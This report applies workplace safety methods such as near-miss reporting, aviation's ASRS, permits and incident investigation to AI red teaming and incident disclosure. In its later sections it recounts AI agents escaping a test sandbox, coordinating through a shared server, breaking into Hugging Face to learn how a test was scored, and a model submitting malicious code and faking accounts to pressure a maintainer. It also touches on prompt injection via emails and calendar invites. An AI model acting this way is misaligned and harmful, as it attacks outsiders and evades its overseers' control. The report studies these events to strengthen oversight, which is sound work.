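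The average time to a verified fix can look best when the hardest problems are still open. Suppose a red team records ten findings on 1 January, and by the end of June the company has fixed only six, each within ten days. The average for completed fixes is at most ten days, even though four findings have been open for six months. The company should also report the share of findings fixed by the deadline and the age of the oldest open finding.

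When a fix stops only some of the attacks in a register entry, the team should split the entry, but only after counting recurrences. Otherwise every recurrence becomes a new class and the recurrence rate is always zero. To count recurrences, the team should compare each new attack with the class as it stood when the owner declared the fix complete.

The share of changes retested before they take effect should be calculated from all changes, including updates that a supplier makes without notice. These updates would lower the organization's score because it can't retest them in advance, but they could also introduce a weakness unnoticed. Each type of change also needs a minimum test, so that a five-minute check doesn't count as much as a week of new attacks.

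Expert hours per break is the least precise of the five because severe breaks are rare. In tests of Anthropic's newer classifiers, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours. If breaks come at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 300 to 67,000 hours per break. A company that finds none in 200 hours should report "no breaks in 200 hours" and describe who did the testing. The figure may also change as attackers get better tools, even if the safeguards stay the same.

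Hopkins warns that people can often improve measures of activity by doing the activity badly. A manager can meet a training target without lying by shortening the course and putting more people through it, whereas understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty. Of the five proposals, time to a fix and the share of changes retested are the most vulnerable to this problem, so a company should be especially careful about tying bonuses to them.

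Dropping an indicator from bonuses also has risks, as the overdue safety tasks at Texas City suggest. Hopkins advises managers to investigate first when an activity indicator gets worse, because the staff may lack the resources to do the work.

### What a red team finding measures

Hopkins examines a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator that includes three kinds of measure, which he illustrates with alarms:

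- the share of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule
- the share of alarms that fail those tests
- the number of alarms that fail in use

A failed test is a leading indicator under the regulator's formal definition. But the guide also defines lagging indicators as measures of bad outcomes, and a failed test is a bad outcome because it shows that the plant was running without a working alarm.

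A red team finding has the same ambiguity. It is a lagging indicator for the safeguard, which has already failed and may have been weak for months, but a leading indicator for the public, because the red team has found the weakness before anyone is known to have been harmed. Hopkins thinks the label matters little as long as the indicator measures how well controls work. For a red team, though, the two meanings call for different responses. The company has to fix the safeguard, and it should also search its records for signs that a real attacker has already exploited the weakness. If the shop finds last month's false refunds in its accounts, the red team's finding was a lagging indicator for its customers too.

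A change in the number of findings is harder to interpret. If a red team finds 8 vulnerability classes in January and 16 in July, the system may have got worse or the red team may have improved. The rise in reported injuries at companies that questioned TRIR was similarly ambiguous.

The clearest way to tell whether a change in findings comes from the system or the test is to keep the test the same and change only the system. Suppose the January team spent 100 hours on version 1 of an assistant, and the July team spent 100 hours on version 2 with a better attack tool. The company kept a copy of version 1, so it has another team attack that copy for 100 hours with the new tool. This team finds 32 classes of vulnerability, twice as many as the July team found in version 2, so the January figure was low because the test was weaker. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and the findings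 were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

The teams should be equally skilled, ideally with testers assigned at random to one version or the other. If the July team tested both versions in turn, it would start on version 1 already knowing 16 kinds of attack that might work. Both teams also need the same definition of a vulnerability class, and someone who doesn't know which version each finding came from should do the counting.

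Comparing findings per hour is a poor substitute for giving each round of testing equal effort. Testers usually find the easiest weaknesses first, so the second hundred hours tends to produce fewer new findings than the first. A company that doubled its testing time could see its findings per hour fall and wrongly conclude that the system had become safer.

A company that uses a vendor's model may have no access to the old version. It can still reserve part of every round for a standard test, keeping the hours, tools and level of tester experience the same each time, and count those findings separately. The team can spend the rest of its time on new tools and more unusual ideas, where a high number of findings is welcome.

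## Near-miss reporting

A red team's standard test can reveal only the weaknesses it covers. The people who use and support a system also see it fail outside the test, often without harm. Workplaces call these harmless events near misses. For example, a worker's sleeve might catch in a press's drive belt without injuring the worker. Employers collect reports of near misses because they are common and can reveal a hazard before it injures somebody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm.

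A near-miss report is more useful as a description than as a number. If the press operator writes that the guard takes too long to unbolt, the workshop knows what to fix. A total that combines this report with others about wet floors and loose shelves has the same problem as Heinrich's triangle.

Reporting also costs money. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* warns that many reports only remind managers of hazards they already understand but find hard to avoid, and that the same money might pay for safety improvements. For example, a workshop with five reports about the same machine guard would benefit more from repairing its hinge than from collecting a sixth report.

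### Why near misses go unreported

Even injuries often go unreported. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical data on their workers. The logs omitted 47% of eligible injuries at companies with a good safety climate and 81% at companies with a poor one. Probst and Estrada (2010) surveyed 425 workers and found about 2.5 unreported accidents for every reported one. Near misses are harder to count because they leave no medical records, but they probably go unreported at least as often.

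One reason people don't report near misses is fear of blame. A press operator who had taken the guard off would have to admit it in the report. Wei and Heim describe fear of being identified and punished as a primary reason people stay silent, and note that it persists even in anonymous systems. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

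Bonuses for avoiding incidents can further discourage reporting. Suppose ten workers each get $200 for a month without incidents, and a torn sleeve counts as an incident. Whoever reports one costs the crew $2,000, and nobody would have known about it otherwise. A company that pays its product teams for having few AI incidents would create the same incentive.

People also stop reporting when nothing seems to happen afterward. A support worker who reports a strange refund and never hears back has little reason to report the next one. A short reply, even one explaining why the company won't act, shows that somebody read the report.

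### When a near miss looks like a success

A near miss can teach the wrong lesson even when everybody knows about it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft because of time pressure. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at the right angle to the sun. In the third, the angle was wrong and the spacecraft was lost.

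The manager had made the same decisions each time. Participants rated those decisions about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone had the same information about the odds of damage, but those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive. They accepted the stated odds, but the odds felt less dangerous to them.

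Outside an experiment, nobody knows the exact odds, so it is reasonable to treat a lucky escape as evidence of safety, but only weak evidence. Five escapes in five independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when a description of a near miss emphasized how close it had come to disaster. Suppose the shop's AI assistant pays a fraudulent refund to an expired card, and the bank returns the money. Reporting this as "no loss to the company" would be accurate, but "the assistant paid a thief, and only an expired card prevented a loss" is more likely to get the assistant fixed.

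### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

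The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA then arranged for NASA to collect and analyze reports, since NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

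NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. Anyone can file one, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. Airlines can also forward reports from their own systems.
2. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. These reports keep the names.
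3. If a report describes a current hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts an organization that can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
4. An analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that has the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts combine reports of the same event, remove other identifying details, and add selected reports to a public database. NASA destroys the originals.
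6. NASA publishes lessons in studies and in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

The returned strip is also the reporter's proof for claiming limited immunity. The FAA can't use the report itself to punish anybody, except when it concerns a crime or an accident, but it may learn about a violation in some other way. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

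- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot can file any number of reports, but a finding of violation counts against them for five years even if the FAA waived the penalty. This limits protection for repeat violators without discouraging them from reporting.

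In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using NASA's reporting system. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of restricted airspace, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. Nothing bad happened, but overlapping calls could cause the same misunderstanding in heavier traffic. Accascina reported the incident because NASA was not trying to assign blame and the report brought limited immunity.

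ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Some fixes are small, such as the correction an FAA official scheduled in 2023 after an alert about two charts that disagreed on the direction of a holding pattern. Others are much larger, such as the 1981 rule against nonessential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight, which NASA says had considerable input from ASRS.

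NASA says it is impossible to know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't help estimate this, because it depends on people's willingness to file. Reports rose about 22-fold, from about 400 a month at the start to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. The database isn't a random sample either, since FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that enter it at less than 20%.

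The design has also been difficult to copy. NASA runs a similar system for American railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator may be necessary, but they don't guarantee that companies will join.

### What counts as a near miss in AI

Wei and Heim distinguish an AI incident from an AI issue, which is a condition that could lead to an incident. A drive belt without a guard is an issue, and a sleeve torn by the belt is an incident. This distinction helps an AI company decide where to record events. The sorting below is an inference from workplace practice, with examples from the shop's refund assistant.

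| Event | Example | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Red team finding | A tester gets a false refund from a test copy of the assistant | Hazard register |
| Real attack stopped by the first safeguard | A filter blocks a customer's email with hidden instructions | Automatic count |
| Real attack stopped by a later safeguard | The filter misses the email, but the refund cap blocks the payment | Near-miss report |
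| Failure that happened to do no harm | The assistant pays a thief, but the card has expired | Near-miss report and a search for similar payments |

A red team finding isn't a near miss, because the team planned the attack and no customer's money was at risk. If findings went into the near-miss system as well as the register, a month with more testing would look more dangerous for customers. However, a test that reaches somebody else's computers is an incident, even though the company planned the test. OpenAI's agents caused such an incident in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

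Attacks that the first safeguard stops are too common to investigate one by one. A shop whose filter blocks 20,000 emails a month should count them, watch for sudden changes, and have somebody look at any new attack method. When an attack gets past a safeguard that should have stopped it, the shop needs a report even if the next safeguard, such as a refund cap, worked. Otherwise the shop may not notice the filter's failure until somebody raises the cap.

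Some near misses don't involve an attacker. A shop's AI assistant might send one customer's address to another, who deletes the message and tells the shop. The cause could be a database error that would expose thousands of addresses the next time, so such incidents belong in the reporting system too.

Each report should record what the system did, which safeguards failed, what prevented the harm, and whether that was a safeguard or luck. Dillon and Tinsley's results are the reason for including the last item. A support worker may not know these details, so they should be able to submit a few plain sentences and have an investigator add the rest.

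### Lessons from nine industries

In a study presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because people are less likely to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. A government that wants both probably needs separate systems, such as a confidential one for near misses and a mandatory one for serious harm.

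They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, since each sees different events. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. In a European survey of people who had problems with products, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Customers would similarly complain to the shop about a strange refund, so the developer of the underlying model would hear about it only if the shop passed the complaint on.

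A mandatory system needs to define precisely what companies must report. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI law that exempted events "during testing" might create a similar loophole.

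Overlapping rules are also a problem. In cybersecurity, 22 US agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the data harder to combine. Wei and Heim suggest that companies could file a short first report soon after a severe incident and add details after investigating.

The study is a limited guide for red teams because it does not weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs, and it mainly concerns accidents and violations of rights. Wei and Heim warn that security incidents, in which outsiders attack a system, may need different processes because sharing details about vulnerabilities is risky. Their advice therefore applies more directly to the misdirected address than to the email with hidden instructions.

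### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for an incident-sharing system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies that drafted it. The alliance has more than 120 members, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

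Organizations that joined would have to report certain near misses, as well as any case in which an AI system gets into another organization's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would still have to report an event if its agent had mistaken a real network for a simulation.

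The draft sets several deadlines:

| Deadline | What the organization does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the fix |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft, and the others come from Axios. Organizations would also have to keep the prompts, a trace of the agent's actions, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. This evidence could show whether an agent had more access than it needed, which a written summary might leave out. It would also be valuable to a thief, so the organization should replace any exposed passwords or keys before storing the evidence.

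The SAFE proposal cites ASRS as a model, but many of the events on SAFE's list have already affected somebody else, and ASRS passes accidents and crimes to other agencies. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. That comparison fits accident investigation better than ASRS, which relies on people's written accounts and phone calls. SAFE would therefore combine near-miss reporting with accident investigation, which American aviation assigns to separate organizations.

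SAFE also offers no safe harbor, which is a promise of legal protection for those who report. A company that admits its agent broke into a customer's system could face a lawsuit based on that admission. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. This may be true of information about outside threats, which security companies already share, but reporting a failure of one's own product takes more trust.

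Accascina's main criticism is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Companies would run SAFE, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public institutions to help define what counts as an incident, and wants the lessons to be public by default while individual reports stay confidential. Exceptions would be narrow and temporary, and the company whose product failed would not decide alone whether to publish.

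In a comment on the article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's incidents. Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without anyone reporting it, whereas an AI company may be the only one with evidence of what its agents did. A voluntary system has little leverage over a company that stays silent. Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because so few companies build the most capable models that the details of an incident may reveal which one was involved.

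OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when the SAFE draft came out. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and no adopted version seems to have appeared since.

### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders also discover flaws, often without access to a company's reporting system. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. It argues that many researchers don't report flaws because they lack legal protection and have nowhere suitable to send them. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several companies' products.

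The paper proposes a standard flaw report, bounties for useful reports, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected. It also provides legal language that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper led by Longpre, asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing.

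Account suspensions matter because red teaming can look exactly like misuse. Someone who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has to ask for dangerous medical advice, perhaps hundreds of times. If the company closes the account, the researcher can't use it to continue testing or confirm that a fix works.

A pilot needs protection for admitting their own mistake, while a researcher needs it for finding a company's mistake. A company can give researchers some protection by changing its terms of use. But those terms don't bind other companies, so a researcher who tests an assistant connected to another company's calendar may need permission from both. Companies can also reasonably exclude from this protection any testing that exposes real customers' data or continues after the flaw is clear.

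### Legal duties to report

Legal duties to report mostly begin after serious harm has occurred. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A refund that fails because of an expired card is far below this threshold. The EU's whistleblower law protects workers from retaliation if they report violations of the Act.

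The AI Office can also request information itself. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first requests under the Act in October 2026, asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests.

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It bans retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These updates address the lack of feedback that discourages reporting in workplaces.

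New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on the state's general labor law.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

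Arnold and Llerena conclude that the break-in at Hugging Face arguably met none of the four criteria. Nobody was injured, and it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to complete their task. They object that a company may need a full investigation to decide whether the law applies, even though the report is meant to start one. They would base the duty to report on how much an event reveals about risk, so that an unexpected security failure would count even if it did no harm.

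A broader reporting duty could discourage testing if legislators wrote it carelessly. If companies had to report every severe red team finding, those that tested least would have the least to report and would look safest. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, along with anonymous, combined reports, so that companies aren't penalized for testing. The requirement to test would have to come first, because anonymous reports do little good if companies stop producing findings.

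Federal rules may follow. At its first meeting in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's AI task force, assigned an official to set up incident reporting mechanisms (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

### When a report helps attackers

The most serious objection to copying workplace reporting is that the reports could help attackers. A published prompt that makes an assistant issue refunds would help other shops protect themselves, but thieves might use it first. A company has to restrict access to the working prompts in its hazard register for this reason, and sharing reports between companies carries the same risk on a larger scale.

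Security researchers usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes. The deadline puts pressure on the developer, and most users should have the fix by the time attackers read about the flaw.

This works best when a flaw affects one product and has a fix. Suppose instead that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make 30 companies' assistants forward private messages. If all 30 are told about the flaw and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the report, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will. Telling fewer companies would reduce this risk but leave more users exposed. The coordination center that Longpre and Appel propose could decide whom to tell and in what order, though it would also be a valuable target for hackers.

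A 90-day deadline also assumes that a fix is possible. Some weaknesses are in the model itself, and developers may have no reliable way to remove them. People can also keep using downloaded copies of an open-weight model after the developer releases a safer version. Publishing after 90 days anyway may help attackers more than defenders, but researchers who wait for a complete fix may never publish.

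The safeguard can often be shared before the details of the attack. The 30 companies could learn at once that invitations can contain hostile instructions, and that requiring the user's approval before the assistant forwards anything reduces the danger. They don't all need the exact text of the attack. A few testers at each company could get it later through a restricted channel to check their defenses. SAFE's draft envisions publishing detection rules, reference configurations and reusable tests, but the tests need more care because a good test for a vulnerability may contain a working attack.

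If the deadline passes without a fix, someone outside the affected companies should review whether secrecy still protects users. If criminals already use the attack, there is less reason to withhold the details. If they don't appear to, the reviewer could extend secrecy for a fixed period and publish more general advice.

This approach works for the refund assistant because shops can limit what it does even if they can't repair the model. It doesn't work as well for a jailbreak that makes an open-weight model give instructions for building a weapon, because people can use the model without going through a shop or platform that could limit it. Publishing the details would mainly help people who want the instructions, so the report should go only to the developer and to government specialists who can work on other barriers, such as controls on materials.

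## Harm caused by testing, and how it is investigated

Red teaming can itself cause harm. Testers may spend hours coaxing hateful or violent material out of a model, and in July 2026 two tests of AI agents ended in attacks on outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Workplace safety applies directly to the testers, because red teaming is their job, but only by analogy to the outsiders.

### Testers' mental health

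Unlike a social media content moderator, who looks at harmful material that other people made, a red teamer has to think up a harmful request, write it in the voice of somebody who means it, and keep trying until the model complies. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing this part is a workplace hazard. One of the main concerns it raises is moral injury, the guilt and shame people can feel after acting against their own values.

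Knowing that the other party is a machine may not fully protect testers. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual student. The participants knew the student wasn't real, but they showed physical signs of stress even when it communicated only in text.

The interview evidence comes mainly from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 they interviewed 22 people who moderate content, label data or red team AI systems, and surveyed 67. Seven of the interviewees and nine of the survey respondents did red teaming. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors write, then brought the language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because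 somebody else had come up with them.

These interviews help explain how the work can hurt people, but the sample is too small to show how often it does. Among the 67 survey respondents, sleep was between fair and good on average and nightmares were rare, though people with longer unbroken exposure tended to sleep worse. The median red teamer dealt with harmful material for 15 hours a week, while most respondents overall did so for 30 to 40.

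Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured distress in 20 people from South Korea's regional universities, whose graduates often face prejudice. Participants were assessed before and after spending 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to repeat stereotypes about people from these universities. The average rise in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because they had reactions such as a pounding heart or shame. Fourteen of the 20 still said the session was too short.

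The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of provoking insults from the effect of reading them. It also measured distress only on the day. The researchers screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma, so a team recruited without screening might react more strongly.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teamers with content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder while many platforms were slow to respond. Researchers have studied moderators for longer, but cause and effect are hard to separate there too. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which compares moderators with technology support and data labeling workers, concludes that moderation may put some people at higher risk of mental health problems, but does not claim that it causes them.

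### Protecting testers

Pendse and colleagues suggest protecting red teamers with methods from other jobs. Actors use routines to step out of a role, and a red teamer could do something similar by keeping a separate computer account for attacks. Some war journalists treat disturbing images like radiation and limit their exposure. Content moderators shrink images, turn off the sound and talk to colleagues. One study of moderators linked talking to colleagues with lower distress but found no significant link between distress and using mental health services. The services may still help, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to use them.

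Support only helps if people feel able to use it. All nine red teamers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only five had used it. Gillespie and colleagues describe organizers who called a public red teaming event safe because nobody had visited the on-call therapists. Stigma and fear for their jobs can keep people from seeking help. A right to opt out is similarly weak when an employee isn't in a position to refuse a request.

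ISO 45003, a guideline that ISO published in 2021 to accompany ISO 45001, covers psychological risks at work. Its list of hazards includes exposure to events that can cause trauma, along with excessive workloads, isolated work and harassment. An employer following it would manage these hazards through the same cycle as physical ones. The employer would first look to change how the work is organized, then to train workers, and then to provide support and rehabilitation for people the work has already harmed.

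Counseling is worth having, but it comes last, as gloves do in the hierarchy of controls. A red team's manager would first ask whether anyone has to see the worst material. Software could generate and classify the most graphic images, with a person checking a small blurred sample. The manager could also cap unbroken sessions at an hour or two and let people decline a topic without giving a reason. Pendse and colleagues warn that automation may leave people with only the strangest and most disturbing cases.

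ISO 45003 is only advisory, and legal duties differ by country. British employers must assess the risk of work-related stress as they would any other risk. In the United States, employers' general duty covers recognized hazards likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", which makes it a poor fit for moral injury. Many red teamers are contractors or volunteers, who may not have an employee's legal protections. ISO 45001 defines workers more broadly, to include anyone who works under the organization's control, paid or unpaid.

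### Two tests that reached real targets

Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one trained to be very persistent. OpenAI switched off certain safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages.

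The agents were also supposed to work separately. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the same server, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

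Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had several chances to stop the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on a task that needs a file they can't reach, start leaving each other notes on the package server. |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices notes and forbidden internet access. |
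| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the software exploitation test. The on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After the server crashes, staff discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and start making fixes. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
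| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an inquiry that connects the two incidents. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists the week-long delay in detection among the main findings.

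METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts described an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they inferred that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

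OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. It withdrew the test, shut down the persistent model and began rebuilding the affected systems. In November, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*Los Angeles Times*, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", 2026).

The other July case was much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*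 (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said attacking would be harmful when asked separately. Telling a model whom it might hurt is an administrative control, and the replays are good evidence against relying on it.

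### Permits and isolation

Some jobs, such as welding near fuel, repairing a machine's drive or entering a tank, are too dangerous for ordinary workplace rules. Many employers allow such a job only with a written permit, which states the task, the place, the precautions and the hours. Someone authorized to approve the work signs the permit, which expires at a set time.

The main precaution for repairs is isolating the machine from its energy sources. US rules require the worker to cut the machine's power, lock the switch, release any stored energy and then verify that it is isolated, usually by trying to start it. For entry into tanks and similar spaces, the rules also require an attendant outside and a supervisor who must end the job and cancel the entry permit if a prohibited condition arises.

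The permit below adapts these rules to AI testing at a fictional company that wants to know whether its agents can break into a practice network.

| Part of the permit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job and period | 20 runs of agent version 4, from 9:00 to 17:00 on 12 January 2027 |
| Allowed targets | The practice network only |
| Isolation | No connection to the internet or to company systems. Staff copy in all software beforehand. Each run has its own passwords. |
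| Check before the start | A tester from outside the project spends two days trying to get out, with help from the most capable agent available. |
| Who watches | The duty engineer, using live logs that the agents can't edit |
| Who can stop the test | The duty engineer, without asking the project's manager |
| What cancels the permit | Contact with anything outside the practice network, contact between runs, or a gap in the logs |
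| Restart | A new permit, after staff have found the cause and repeated the isolation check |

With a permit like this, the alert of 27 June would have ended OpenAI's test. The on-call staff would not have had to decide whether the activity was bad enough to stop, and anyone who wanted to continue would have had to justify a restart.

The restart on 7 July is harder to prevent this way. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents then found and used a previously unknown flaw, which an isolation check might also have missed. Trying to start a locked machine is a reliable test of the lock because a machine, unlike an agent, can't search for a way around it. For a highly capable agent, removing a connection is safer than guarding it, and OpenAI eventually removed the package server from the test environment.

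The UK institute's test needed a different precaution because the internet access was deliberate. Its permit could have listed the sites the model could contact and required a person to approve anything the model tried to send to an outsider.

Permits fail when the information in them doesn't reach the right people. On 6 July 1988, the day crew on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump. The night crew didn't see the permit that recorded this and started the pump. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. OpenAI had a similar communication gap. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in May, but OpenAI says the board's existence was "not apparent" in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response.

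### Looking past the last error

A workplace investigation starts by preserving evidence, before repairs or a restart can destroy it. Investigators then build a timeline from records, physical evidence and interviews. For each event, they look for what made it possible, including conditions that had existed for months and decisions by people who were nowhere near the accident.

The last error before the harm, such as the press operator removing the guard, is usually the easiest to find and the least useful. At OpenAI, that error was a software flaw that let agents onto the internet. Fixing only that flaw would leave the company exposed to other flaws.

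*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for this kind of investigation. It divides causes into system factors (choices in training and design), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools), and cognitive errors (the agent misunderstands something or makes a bad decision).

The framework fits much of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had trained one model for persistence and collaboration, partly while agents could already use a message board. That training was a system factor. The shared server and the tasks that turned out to be impossible were contextual factors. Forlini reports that the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents made a cognitive error in believing that the scoring system would check their methods.

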